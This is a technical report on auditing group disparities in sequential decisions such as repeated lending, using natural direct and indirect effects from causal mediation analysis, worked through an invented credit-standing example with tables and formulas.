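# Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Auditing Whether a Policy Treats Groups Differently Through the Environment State

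## Why a gap between groups does not show where it came from

Natural direct and indirect effects come from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the routes by which a cause produces its effect. They divide that effect into an indirect part, which runs through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which does not. Here the cause is either membership of a social group or a decision rule, and the intermediate variable is a person's recorded circumstances, which the rule keeps changing. Banks, employers and hospitals make repeated decisions about the same people, and each decision changes the circumstances in which they make the next one. A large gap can develop between two groups under such a rule even when no decision uses group membership. The gap is easy to measure, but its origin is hard to identify, and collecting more data does not always help.

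### Decisions that change the next decision

Most work on fairness in machine learning concerns one-off predictions, where a model scores an applicant and someone checks whether it scores two groups alike. In lending, one decision can affect later ones, because a borrower who gets a loan and repays it applies next time with a better record. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about hiring, and notes that researchers customarily treat such cases as sequential decision problems because the consequences of a decision can last arbitrarily long.

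The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each state and action lead to the next state and to a reward. In lending, the state $S_t$ is the applicant's credit standing at step $t$, the action $A_t$ is 1 if the lender approves the loan and 0 if it refuses, and the reward $R_t$ is a number measuring how well the step turned out. For this kind of audit, the reward should measure how the borrower fares, not what the bank earns. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action, so a default eight years ago matters only to the extent that today's credit standing reflects it.

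A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics are the mechanism that turns the current state and the lender's action into the next state and the reward. A trajectory is one run of the process, such as bad standing, approved, good standing, approved, good standing. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

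Group membership is one more variable, $Z$, equal to 0 or 1. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) call the resulting model a Fair-MDP in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. $Z$ stays fixed for the whole trajectory and may influence the starting state, the decisions and every transition. Strictly speaking, the process is Markov only within a group, because $Z$ can affect every step directly, not just through the state.

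### A lender that ignores group

Let $S_t = 1$ mean good credit standing and $S_t = 0$ bad. At the start, 40 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1 are in good standing. The lender ignores group and approves with probability $0.2 + 0.6S_t$, which means 20 percent of applicants in bad standing and 80 percent of those in good. The next standing is good with probability

$$0.2 + 0.4S_t + 0.1A_t + 0.1Z + 0.1A_tZ,$$

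and the reward is simply the next standing, $R_t = S_{t+1}$. The numbers are invented. Good standing today adds 0.4 to the chance of good standing tomorrow, and a loan adds 0.1. Belonging to group 1 adds 0.1 with or without a loan, perhaps because of a steadier local job market. The last term makes a loan worth a further 0.1 to members of group 1, who may get cheaper terms, so approval helps them twice as much.

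In group 0 the lender approves $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.44$ of applicants. The share in good standing after one decision is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.44 = 0.404$. In group 1 the approval rate is 0.56 and the share in good standing is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.56 = 0.652$. Putting these shares back into the same formulas gives the averages after the second decision.

| Share in good standing | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
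|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| After one decision | 0.404 | 0.652 | 0.248 |
| After two decisions | 0.406 | 0.679 | 0.273 |

Group 0 barely moves while group 1 climbs. If nothing else changed, the two would settle near 0.407 and 0.708.

### Interventions and potential outcomes

A structural causal model specifies what causes what, which transition probabilities alone do not. It writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, with the noise terms independent of one another. For the lender, $A_t = 1$ whenever a random number $U^A_t$ is at most $0.2 + 0.6S_t$, and $S_{t+1} = 1$ whenever another random number $U^S_{t+1}$ is at most the probability displayed above. Both numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The noise stands for everything in a borrower's year that the model leaves out, such as an illness or an inheritance. Deng, Jiang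 and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, turn a decision process with groups into a causal model in the same way. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that some authors use the term "structural causal model" without assuming independent noise, but this report relies on that assumption later.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention $do(A_t = 1)$ replaces the lender's rule with the constant 1, so every applicant is approved. Its effect can differ from the gap between the applicants the lender chose to approve and those it refused. In group 0, 59 percent of applicants approved in the first round are in good standing afterwards, compared with 26 percent of those refused, a difference of 33 points. If the lender approved everyone in group 0, 46 percent would be in good standing, and if it approved no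 one, 36 percent would be. The loan therefore accounts for 10 of the 33 points. The other 23 arise because the lender is more likely to approve people who were already in good standing.

An auditor will often want to replace the whole rule, $0.2 + 0.6S_t$, with another function and let the process run, rather than replace a single decision. Creager and colleagues call this a policy intervention. Both kinds of intervention assume that the other equations stay the same, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. They warn that this assumption can fail, for instance when a treatment changes people's behaviour in ways the model omits. If a bank announced that it would approve everybody, its borrowers' repayment habits might well change too.

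Potential outcomes express the same idea for one person. Suppose a borrower in group 0 is in good standing and has a noise term of 0.65 for the next step. With a loan, the threshold is 0.7, so the borrower stays in good standing ($S_2(A_1{=}1) = 1$). Without a loan, the threshold is 0.6, so the borrower loses good standing ($S_2(A_1{=}0) = 0$). The lender's records can contain only the potential outcome for the decision it actually took. This link between the observed and potential outcomes is called consistency. Statisticians call the inability to observe the other outcome the fundamental problem of causal inference. It is why they mostly study averages such as the total effect, $E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes with the cause set to 1 and to 0. The same notation can be used with group membership as the cause, though whether race or sex can be a cause in this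 sense is disputed.

### What the gap mixes together

Deng and colleagues trace inequality in a sequential problem to the past, the decisions and the dynamics. All three contribute to the gap of 0.248. Group 1 began 20 points ahead, and the dynamics favour it even when nobody gets a loan. The decisions are also unequal. The same rule applies to everyone, but it favours people in good standing, and group 1 has more of them, so 56 percent of group 1 is approved compared with 44 percent of the other group. Even when two people get the same decision, the consequences differ, since a loan is worth 0.1 to one and 0.2 to the other.

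Removing the differences in start and dynamics one at a time does not fully divide the gap between them. If both groups had group 0's dynamics but kept their own starts, the gap after one decision would be 0.092. If both had group 0's start but kept their own dynamics, it would be 0.144. These add up to 0.236, which is 0.012 less than the full gap. The remaining 0.012 comes from the start and the dynamics together, because group 1's better start brings it more loans and loans are worth more to group 1. The amount of the gap due to the unequal start is therefore undefined until we specify the values of the other variables. Natural direct and indirect effects do this by holding the intermediate variable at the value it would have had under the other group membership.

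An inherited gap can shrink or grow, depending on the dynamics. If both groups follow group 0's dynamics, the 20-point head start shrinks to 9 points after one decision and 4 after two. Creager and colleagues describe a case where the gap grows. Approval raises a person's score, refusal lowers it, and everyone faces the same cutoff. The group that starts higher can then keep rising while the other falls, even though the decision rule does not use group membership.

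### Why the usual comparisons do not help

The most familiar check compares approval rates. Suppose the lender equalised them by approving half of all applicants, whatever their standing. After one decision, the shares in good standing would be 0.41 and 0.64, so the gap would still be 0.23. Approving everybody would give 0.46 and 0.74, a gap of 0.28, and approving nobody would give 0.36 and 0.54, a gap of 0.18. The policy that is best for both groups therefore produces the widest gap, and an auditor who ranked these policies by the gap would choose approving nobody, which is worst for both groups. Deng and colleagues make the general point that consistent decisions do not guarantee equal long-run well-being, and that equal states do not guarantee it either if the environment rewards one group more for the same state.

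Average outcomes do not show where a gap came from either. A second hypothetical lender works in a town where 30 percent of group 0 and 70 percent of group 1 start in good standing. This lender approves with probability $0.35 + 0.3S_t$, and the next standing is good with probability $0.183 + 0.59S_t + 0.1A_t$. Neither rule uses group. The approval rates are 0.44 and 0.56, and the shares in good standing after one decision are 0.404 and 0.652. These figures match the first lender's exactly, but here the whole gap comes from the groups' different starting standings. After a second decision, the gap in good standing shrinks from 0.248 to 0.154 in this town, but grows to 0.273 in the first.

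Summing outcomes over a longer period measures the disparity more fully but does not show what causes it. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* sorts existing definitions of long-term fairness into those that minimise disparity accumulated over time and those that use its discounted long-term value, both of which add up gaps.

An auditor with detailed records could tell these two towns apart by checking whether people with the same standing and the same decision fare differently by group. Such records would not be enough in a third town, where the lender can see whether an applicant has savings, which the records omit, and approves exactly those who do. At each step an applicant has savings with probability $0.2 + 0.6S_t$, and the savings raise the next standing by the same amounts that the first example attributed to the loan. Every recorded trajectory has the same probability as in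 the first town, so no number of records can distinguish the two, even though the loans in the third town have no effect. Pearl (2009) gives the general principle in *Causal inference in statistics* that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption". To rule out the third town, an auditor has to know, or assume, what the lender based its decisions on.

### The 2018 lending result

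In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed that fair-looking decisions can leave a group worse off. They modelled a single round of lending in which a bank sets a score cutoff for each group. A borrower's score rises on repayment and falls on default, and a refused applicant's score does not change. They compared a bank free to maximise profit with one that had to lend to both groups at equal rates, and with one that had to lend at equal rates among the people who would repay. Either requirement could raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the parameters. They concluded that common fairness criteria "in general do not promote improvement over time".

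Their simulation used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150, so a loan raised the expected score only if the chance of repayment exceeded two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even at an 80 percent chance of repayment, so on its own it lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise. When the bank had to lend to each group at the same rate, it approved enough Black applicants with poor prospects to lower that group's expected score. When the loss was ten times the profit, the break-even point rose to about 91 percent and the equal-rate rule no longer lowered the group's expected score. Both runs used the same applicants and differed only in how much the bank lost on a default relative to its profit on a repayment.

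The result covers one round, and later work suggests that the number of rounds matters a good deal. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) studies a similar model and defines fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores. In a single round, meeting a strict limit can cost the lender nearly all its profit, even when the two groups have almost identical score distributions. Over many rounds, simple policies that invest in raising scores can eliminate the disparity at low cost.

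### Two questions for an audit

Liu and colleagues vary the bank's policy. They need only the mechanism by which a loan affects a later score, so they deliberately leave aside how race affects a person's circumstances. Deng and colleagues carry out a different audit, in which they keep the policy fixed and vary $Z$.

An auditor can ask two questions about effects through the state. The first is how group membership affects outcomes through it. The auditor holds $\pi$ fixed, compares $Z = 1$ with $Z = 0$, and works out how much of the difference in outcomes comes through credit standing. The second is how the policy affects each group through the state. Here the auditor holds group fixed, compares $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$, and works out how much of the change in later outcomes comes from the credit standings that earlier decisions produced. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term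 Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) use a lender that never approves anyone as the reference. They separate a policy's immediate effect on people's qualifications from its delayed effect through later states, then compare the groups on each.

If we delete the two terms containing $A_t$ from the lending example, loans no longer affect anyone's credit standing. The policy then has no effect through the state, but group membership still does, because group 1 starts higher and good standing tends to last. An auditor could therefore measure a large group effect through credit standing that the lender did nothing to cause. If we instead keep those terms, delete the two containing $Z$, and give both groups the same start, group membership has no effect at all, but the lender's early approvals still raise later standing by the same amount in both groups.

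## Natural direct and indirect effects for a single decision

Removing the differences in start and dynamics one at a time left 0.012 of the lender's 0.248 gap unassigned. Natural direct and indirect effects always add up to the whole gap because their definitions assign the 0.012 to one of the two effects.

### Two ways of holding the mediator still

A mediator $M$ is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. For the lender's first decision, the cause is group membership $Z$, the outcome $Y$ is the applicant's standing after the decision, and the mediator is the pair $(S_1, A_1)$, the applicant's starting standing and the lender's decision. Deng and colleagues also treat state and action as a joint mediator. A direct effect of group is the change in $Y$ when we change group and hold the mediator fixed, but we still have to choose the value at which to hold it.

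One option is to impose the same value $m$ on everybody. If $Y(z,m)$ is a person's outcome with the cause set to $z$ and the mediator set to $m$, the controlled direct effect is

$$\mathrm{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1,m)] - E[Y(0,m)].$$

Each value of $m$ has its own controlled direct effect. In the lending example it is 0.1 if the lender refuses everybody and 0.2 if it approves everybody, whatever standing we assign them. We can't get an indirect effect by subtracting these figures from 0.248. The remainder is 0.148 or 0.048 depending on which we subtract, and in other models it can be nonzero even when the cause does not affect the mediator. Pearl (2001) explains why in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. We can block the route through the mediator by holding variables constant, but we can't block the direct route this way because no variable lies on it.

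The other option is to leave each person's mediator at $M(0)$, the value it would have taken with the cause at 0. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, credit this definition to two epidemiologists, Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Robins and Greenland called the result the pure direct effect, and Pearl kept the definition but changed "pure" to "natural". It relies on a nested counterfactual, $Y(1,M(0))$, which is the outcome with the cause at 1 and the mediator at the value it would have had under 0. The natural direct and indirect effects are

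$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0)], \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(1,M(0))].$$

They add up to the total effect:

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)] = \big(E[Y(1)] - E[Y(1,M(0))]\big) + \big(E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0)]\big)$$
$$= \mathrm{NIE} + \mathrm{NDE}.$$

The proof only adds and subtracts the same term, so it holds for any model in which the nested counterfactual has a meaning.

"Natural" means that the mediator takes the value it would have had for each person without anyone setting it. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, because giving the drug while keeping aspirin at its untreated level of zero has no effect. The controlled direct effect with aspirin imposed is not zero, because the drug then works.

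Pearl also explains why the natural direct effect is useful. Suppose the drug causes headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, and the manufacturer is considering removing this side effect. It needs to know how well the new drug would work among people who take varying amounts of aspirin for other reasons. The average natural direct effect measures this, while the effect with everyone on the same aspirin dose does not.

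### An outcome nobody can observe

Robins and Richardson use a trial in which smoking is the cause, high blood pressure is the mediator and a heart attack is the outcome. To observe $Y(1,M(0))$ for one person, the researchers would have to keep that person from smoking, record their blood pressure, return them to their original state, and then make them smoke while holding their blood pressure at the recorded level. Returning the person to their original state is usually impossible, most obviously when the outcome is death. If someone's blood pressure would be the same whether or not they smoked, $Y(1,M(0))$ equals $Y(1)$, which the trial might well record, but nobody can tell from the records who those people are.

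Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, where each subject experiences both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. An auditor studying group membership cannot run such a trial.

An average can still be within reach when the individual values are not. Pearl derived what became known as the mediation formula:

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid Z=1, M=m]\, P(M=m \mid Z=0).$$

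The first factor is the average outcome in group 1 among people with mediator value $m$. The second is how common that value is in group 0. The formula averages group 1's outcomes as if group 1 had group 0's mix of standings and decisions. The formula relies on assumptions about confounding and about how outcomes in one hypothetical world relate to mediators in another. The lending model satisfies all of these assumptions by construction.

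### The first lending decision

The mediator can take four values.

| Starting standing and decision | Share of group 0 | Share of group 1 | Chance of good standing next, group 0 | Chance of good standing next, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, refused | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bad, approved | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Good, refused | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Good, approved | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

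Combining group 1's chances with group 0's shares gives

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = 0.48 \times 0.3 + 0.12 \times 0.5 + 0.08 \times 0.7 + 0.32 \times 0.9 = 0.548.$$

The average outcomes were 0.404 in group 0 and 0.652 in group 1. The natural direct effect is therefore $0.548 - 0.404 = 0.144$, and the natural indirect effect is $0.652 - 0.548 = 0.104$.

Group 0 would gain 0.144 if its members had group 1's job market and loan terms but kept their own standings and the lender's decisions about them. This gain is the average of the two controlled direct effects, weighted by how often the lender refuses and approves group 0: $0.56 \times 0.1 + 0.44 \times 0.2 = 0.144$. Group 0 would gain a further 0.104 if its members also had group 1's mix of standings and decisions. The mediator includes both standing and decision, so this indirect effect combines the groups' unequal starting standings with the unequal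 approval rates that follow from them. Deng and colleagues point out that this kind of indirect effect is not enough on its own to determine how much responsibility lies with history and how much with the decision-maker.

The calculation distinguishes the first two towns from the previous section, whose figures matched after one decision. In the second town, people with the same standing and the same decision fare equally well whatever their group, so the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is the full 0.248. In the third town, savings affect how people fare but loans do not, yet the direct and indirect effects are 0.144 and 0.104, the same as in the first town. These figures are the correct answer to the question about group membership, but an auditor cannot learn from them whether the lender's approvals helped anybody.

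### Reversing the order

The definitions change the direct route first, with the mediator at its value under group 0, and then change the mediator. We could equally well do it the other way round, comparing the groups directly with the mediator at its value under group 1. This requires the opposite nested counterfactual, which combines group 0's chances with group 1's shares:

$$E[Y(0,M(1))] = 0.32 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 0.3 + 0.12 \times 0.6 + 0.48 \times 0.7 = 0.496.$$

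| Mediator held, for the direct part, at its value under | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.248 |
| Group 1 | 0.156 | 0.092 | 0.248 |

The two orders differ by 0.012. For any given standing and decision, belonging to group 1 adds $0.1 + 0.1A_1$ to the chance of good standing. The average is $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.44$ over group 0's decisions and $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.56$ over group 1's. The difference is $0.1 \times (0.56 - 0.44) = 0.012$, which is the extra effect of a loan in group 1 multiplied by the gap in approval rates. It reflects an interaction between group and approval, and would be zero if loans had the same effect in both groups or if both groups had the same approval rate. Standing does not interact with group, because good standing adds 0.4 for both groups.

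The difference of 0.012 is small, but in other cases it can be large. In Pearl's aspirin example, the patient recovers only with both the drug and the aspirin. If we hold aspirin at its untreated level, the direct effect is zero and the whole recovery counts as indirect. If we hold it at its treated level, the whole recovery counts as direct.

Published definitions of the indirect effect differ in order and in sign. Pearl defines it as $E[Y(0,M(1))] - E[Y(0)]$, which is 0.092 for the lender, and keeps the direct effect at 0.144, so the two effects need not add up to the total. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use $E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(1)]$, which is −0.104, and subtract it from the direct effect to get the total effect. Deng and colleagues do the same. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, define the indirect effect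 with the opposite sign, which gives +0.104. Anyone comparing published audits has to check which definition each one uses.

An auditor should therefore choose the order that fits the audit's question and state it before looking at the results. Otherwise a lender that wants the part involving its own decisions to look small can choose 0.092, and a critic can choose 0.104. If the question is what group 0 would gain from having group 1's standings and approvals while facing its own job market and loan terms, the answer is 0.092. If the question is what group 1 would lose from having group 0's standings and approvals, again while facing its own job market and loan terms, the answer is 0.104. An auditor with no reason to prefer either question can report three parts: 0.144 direct, 0.092 indirect and 0.012 from the interaction.

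### Linear models and percentages

The two orders agree when the average outcome follows a linear model without a product of group and mediator:

$$E[Y \mid Z, S_1, A_1] = \beta_0 + \beta_Z Z + \beta_S S_1 + \beta_A A_1.$$

The direct effect is then $\beta_Z$ at whatever value we hold the mediator. The indirect effect is $\beta_S$ times the difference in average standing plus $\beta_A$ times the difference in approval rates. If we delete the last term, $0.1A_tZ$, from the lending formula, the direct effect is 0.1 and the indirect effect is $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.12 = 0.092$ in both orders. The two orders still agree when the mediator affects the outcome nonlinearly, provided that the average effect of group is the same at every value of the mediator.

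Logistic regression, which analysts often use for yes-or-no outcomes such as good standing, generally fails this condition even without a product term. A given change in a predictor adds a constant to the log-odds, and the same constant moves a probability of 0.5 further than a probability of 0.9. The orders can therefore give different results.

The result can be summarised as a "percentage mediated", the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) propose proportion measures of discrimination along with criteria based on natural effects. For the lender, the percentage mediated is 42 in one order and 37 in the other, which is tolerable. The percentage becomes misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

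Suppose group 1 starts ahead but faces a worse job market, so the chance of good standing at the next step is $0.3 + 0.4S_t + 0.1A_t - 0.08Z$. The indirect effect is 0.092 and the direct effect is −0.08, so the total is 0.012 and the percentage mediated is about 770. If the job-market penalty were 0.1, the total would be −0.008 and the percentage −1,150. If it were 0.092, the total would be zero and the percentage undefined. The indirect effect through standing and approval is the same in all three cases, so an auditor should report the effects themselves rather than relying on the percentage.

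### From mediation to discrimination

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* cites a 1996 American court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else the same. If "everything else" means the qualifications the employee would have had without the change of race, the court is asking about a natural direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim distinguish direct from indirect effects in graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher than women's. Gender could influence admission directly or through the department a student applied to, and most people would judge these two routes very differently.

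The total effect of group, however, does not always equal the gap in the data. The two are equal in the lending example because nothing in the model influences both group and outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, extended the method to cases where something does, and derived a "causal explanation formula" for the whole observed gap. One of their examples is a company that hires solely on education, in a society where education makes people less religious. The hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points. Yet the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects of religion are all zero, because changing somebody's religion would not change their education. They call this third part of a gap spurious, meaning that it comes from variables that are associated with group but are not consequences of it.

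In terms of potential outcomes, one form of their formula splits the observed gap, $E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]$, into three parts:

$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1,M(0)) \mid Z=0] - E[Y(0) \mid Z=0],$$
$$\text{indirect} = E[Y(1) \mid Z=0] - E[Y(1,M(0)) \mid Z=0],$$
$$\text{spurious} = E[Y(1) \mid Z=1] - E[Y(1) \mid Z=0].$$

The direct and indirect parts are natural effects among members of group 0 only. The spurious part compares actual members of group 1 with members of group 0 as they would have fared in group 1. When we add the three lines, the other terms cancel and leave $E[Y(1) \mid Z=1] - E[Y(0) \mid Z=0]$, which is the observed gap.

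For example, suppose that half of group 1 but 30 percent of group 0 is over 40, because of when their families migrated. Being over 40 adds 0.1 to the chance of being in good standing next and has no other effect. The observed gap rises from 0.248 to 0.268. The direct and indirect parts are still 0.144 and 0.104, and the spurious part is $0.1 \times (0.5 - 0.3) = 0.02$. An auditor who ignored age would wrongly add this 0.02 to the direct effect. If age is recorded, the auditor can apply the mediation formula separately to older and younger borrowers and average the results.

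In one simulation, Zhang and Bareinboim found an observed gap of 0.009 even though the natural direct effect was −0.80. The total effect was −0.006, so the indirect effect, defined as the total minus the direct effect, was about +0.79. An auditor who saw only the gap would have found nothing to investigate. Another simulation had a gap of 0.352, which fell to 0.277 without the direct part, 0.306 without the indirect part, and 0.121 without the spurious part. Most of that gap was therefore spurious, and a ban on using group in decisions would have removed only about a fifth of it.

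Plečko and Bareinboim built these quantities into a general framework for auditing decisions, and showed that a natural direct effect of zero does not rule out direct discrimination. In their example, a start-up prefers men among younger applicants and women among older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half of all applicants are young, so the two preferences cancel and the natural direct effect is zero, even though the company considers gender in every decision. Restricting the average to women, who in this example are more often young, gives a direct effect of 3.6 points, and restricting it to young applicants gives the full 20. A zero may therefore only mean that opposite effects cancel in the average, though a nonzero effect does show that a direct route exists.

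Narrower groups can also help the defence. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a second company that favours men by 10 points unless the applicant is highly educated. The average direct effect is 9.2 points, but the company can truthfully reply that the effect is zero among the highly educated applicants it cares most about. An auditor should therefore choose the subgroups in advance, as with the order. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that narrower groups also make it more likely that observational data alone cannot determine the effect.

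*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) applies the three-part split to differences in average predictions and requires the effect to be zero along every route that business necessity does not justify. A large gap can therefore remain if it runs entirely along routes that somebody has judged acceptable. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) divides the spurious part, which almost no earlier method could do. If the lending groups differed in region of birth as well as age, an auditor could then ask how much of the spurious part came from each.

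## Group membership as the cause: splitting the gap at each step

When a lender makes repeated decisions about the same people, each step produces a new gap between groups. In a paper presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2024, Deng and colleagues showed how to split each step's gap in reward into a natural direct and a natural indirect effect of group membership. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is easy to misread because a direct effect at one step becomes part of the indirect effect at the next.

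### The gap in return as a sum of gaps in reward

In Deng and colleagues' causal diagram, $S_t$ influences $A_t$, and both influence $R_t$ and $S_{t+1}$. Arrows also run from $Z$ to every state, action and reward, so group membership may affect any of them directly. To build the model from data, they learn the probability of each next state and reward given the current state, action and group. They then turn these probabilities into a structural causal model, as we did for the lender. Any set of probabilities can be written this way, so the independence of the noise terms is an assumption that the records do not confirm.

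Let $G_t$ be the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the total effect of group on the return is a discounted sum of reward gaps:

$$E[G_t(1)] - E[G_t(0)] = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \big(E[R_{t+k}(1)] - E[R_{t+k}(0)]\big).$$

Each reward gap can now be split separately. The mediator is the pair $(S_t, A_t)$, and treating the two as one avoids having to give the state two values at once. The effects at step $t$ are

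$$\mathrm{NDE}_t = E[R_t(1, S_t(0), A_t(0))] - E[R_t(0)],$$
$$\mathrm{NIE}_t = E[R_t(1)] - E[R_t(1, S_t(0), A_t(0))].$$

We reverse the sign of Deng and colleagues' indirect effect to match ours. The gap in return is then the discounted sum of $\mathrm{NDE}_{t+k} + \mathrm{NIE}_{t+k}$.

Their theorem omits the time subscripts on the grounds that the reward function does not change. The effects still change, because they also depend on how common each state is, which the policy and dynamics keep altering. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating the lender's first gap of 0.248 forever would give a gap in return of 2.48, but the correct figure is 2.91. An auditor therefore has to calculate both effects at each step.

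### The second lending decision

Just before the lender's second decision, 40.4 percent of group 0 and 65.2 percent of group 1 are in good standing, and the lender approves 44.2 and 59.1 percent of them. If group 0 kept its standings and approvals but had group 1's job market and loan terms, the share in good standing afterwards would be

$$0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.404 + 0.2 \times 0.4424 = 0.550.$$

The actual shares are 0.406 and 0.679. The direct effect is therefore 0.144, the indirect effect is 0.129, and the total is 0.273.

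The direct effect has barely changed since the first decision, while the indirect effect has grown from 0.104. The lender may be responsible for the increase, since its approvals are part of the mediator. To check this, we can start both groups with 40 percent in good standing and keep everything else the same.

| | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal starts, first decision | 0.248 | 0.144 | 0.104 |
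| Unequal starts, second decision | 0.273 | 0.144 | 0.129 |
| Equal starts, first decision | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0 |
| Equal starts, second decision | 0.219 | 0.144 | 0.075 |

Even when the two groups start equal, the indirect effect at the second decision is 0.075. The policy also ignores group membership, so this effect comes wholly from the unequal dynamics one step earlier. Those dynamics left 54.8 percent of group 1 and 40.4 percent of group 0 in good standing, a difference of 0.144. In group 1, being in good standing now adds 0.52 to the chance of being in good standing at the next step. Of this, 0.4 comes from the standing itself and 0.12 from a better chance of a loan ($0.6 \times 0.2$). The indirect effect is the product of the two, $0.144 \times 0.52 = 0.075$.

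At every step of this example, the indirect effect is 0.52 times the gap in standing just before the decision. The effect of the unequal start fades because it is multiplied by 0.52 at each step, but the dynamics add a new direct effect each time. In the long run, the gap settles at 0.301 wherever the groups began. More than half of it (0.156) counts as indirect, even though the unequal start no longer contributes and the lender has never treated two people in the same standing differently. The gap of 2.91 in discounted return is 1.44 direct and 1.47 indirect, and the indirect part would still be 1.27 if the groups had started equal.

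A per-step indirect effect therefore cannot be attributed to the policy. If the groups started out equal and the lender approved nobody, the indirect effect at the second decision would still be 0.04, because good standing tends to last. Deng and colleagues note that the arrow from $Z$ to $S_t$ represents both inherited inequality and the direct effect of group on the state, but their split at step $t$ does not separate the two. The difference between 0.075 and 0.04 depends on lending, but to measure the lender's contribution, an auditor has to change the policy rather than the group.

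### Fair dynamics

Deng and colleagues call the dynamics fair if no arrow runs directly from $Z$ to the reward or to the next state. Two people in the same state who receive the same decision then face the same prospects, regardless of their group. The lender's town fails this condition because group 1 has a better job market and cheaper loans. The second town, where the whole gap came from different starting standings, meets it.

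They use the definition to assign responsibility. If the dynamics are fair and the groups are currently in equal states, any later gap must come from decisions that treat the groups differently. They propose measuring inequality in the current state by the difference between the groups' averages, but when the state has more than two values, the argument requires the whole distributions to match. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a credit score of 600, while half of group 1 has 500 and half has 700. A lender that approves scores above 650 will approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, although the averages match and the rule doesn't use group membership.

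It also matters when the records begin. In the example with equal starts, an auditor whose records began just before the second decision would find group 1 ahead by 14 points and might attribute the gap to history, even though the same dynamics the auditor was about to examine had produced it just one step earlier.

To detect unfair dynamics, Deng and colleagues rewrite the direct effect without counterfactuals, which gives a version of Pearl's mediation formula:

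$$\mathrm{NDE}_t = \sum_{s,a} \big(E[R_t \mid Z{=}1, s, a] - E[R_t \mid Z{=}0, s, a]\big)\, P(S_t{=}s, A_t{=}a \mid Z{=}0).$$

A second formula has $S_{t+1}$ in place of $R_t$. The proof has three steps:

1. They write the nested counterfactual as an average over the states and actions that group 0 would have had.
2. They use the independence of the noise terms. Knowing which state and action a person would have had under $Z=0$ tells us nothing about the noise in that person's reward, so we can replace the reward's conditional average with $E[R_t(z,s,a)]$, the average if someone set group, state and action by intervention.
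3. They replace this interventional average with the average reward observed among people with that group, state and action. This is valid if no unrecorded variable influences both the reward and any of the other three.

For the lender, the two formulas coincide because the reward is the next standing. In general an auditor needs both, since an environment could give the groups equal rewards at one step while moving one group into worse states at the next. Neither formula requires a particular functional form, such as a linear model.

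Deng and colleagues argue that when the dynamics are unfair, equal long-run returns require treating the groups differently. In the lending example, the only way to equalise long-run standing is to approve everyone in group 0 and no one in group 1. Half of each group would then end up in good standing, compared with 41 and 71 percent under the present rule. Whether a lender may or should do this is a legal and moral question.

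### Direct effects that cancel

If the assumptions hold, a nonzero direct effect on the reward or the next state shows that the dynamics are unfair. But opposite effects can cancel to give zero, as the start-up's preferences for men and women did. In a sequential problem, effects can also cancel across states. Suppose belonging to group 1 raises the probability of being in good standing at the next step by 0.1 for people now in good standing, and lowers it by 0.1 for people now in bad standing. If half of group 0 is in each state, the natural direct effect is $0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0$, even though group membership affects everyone.

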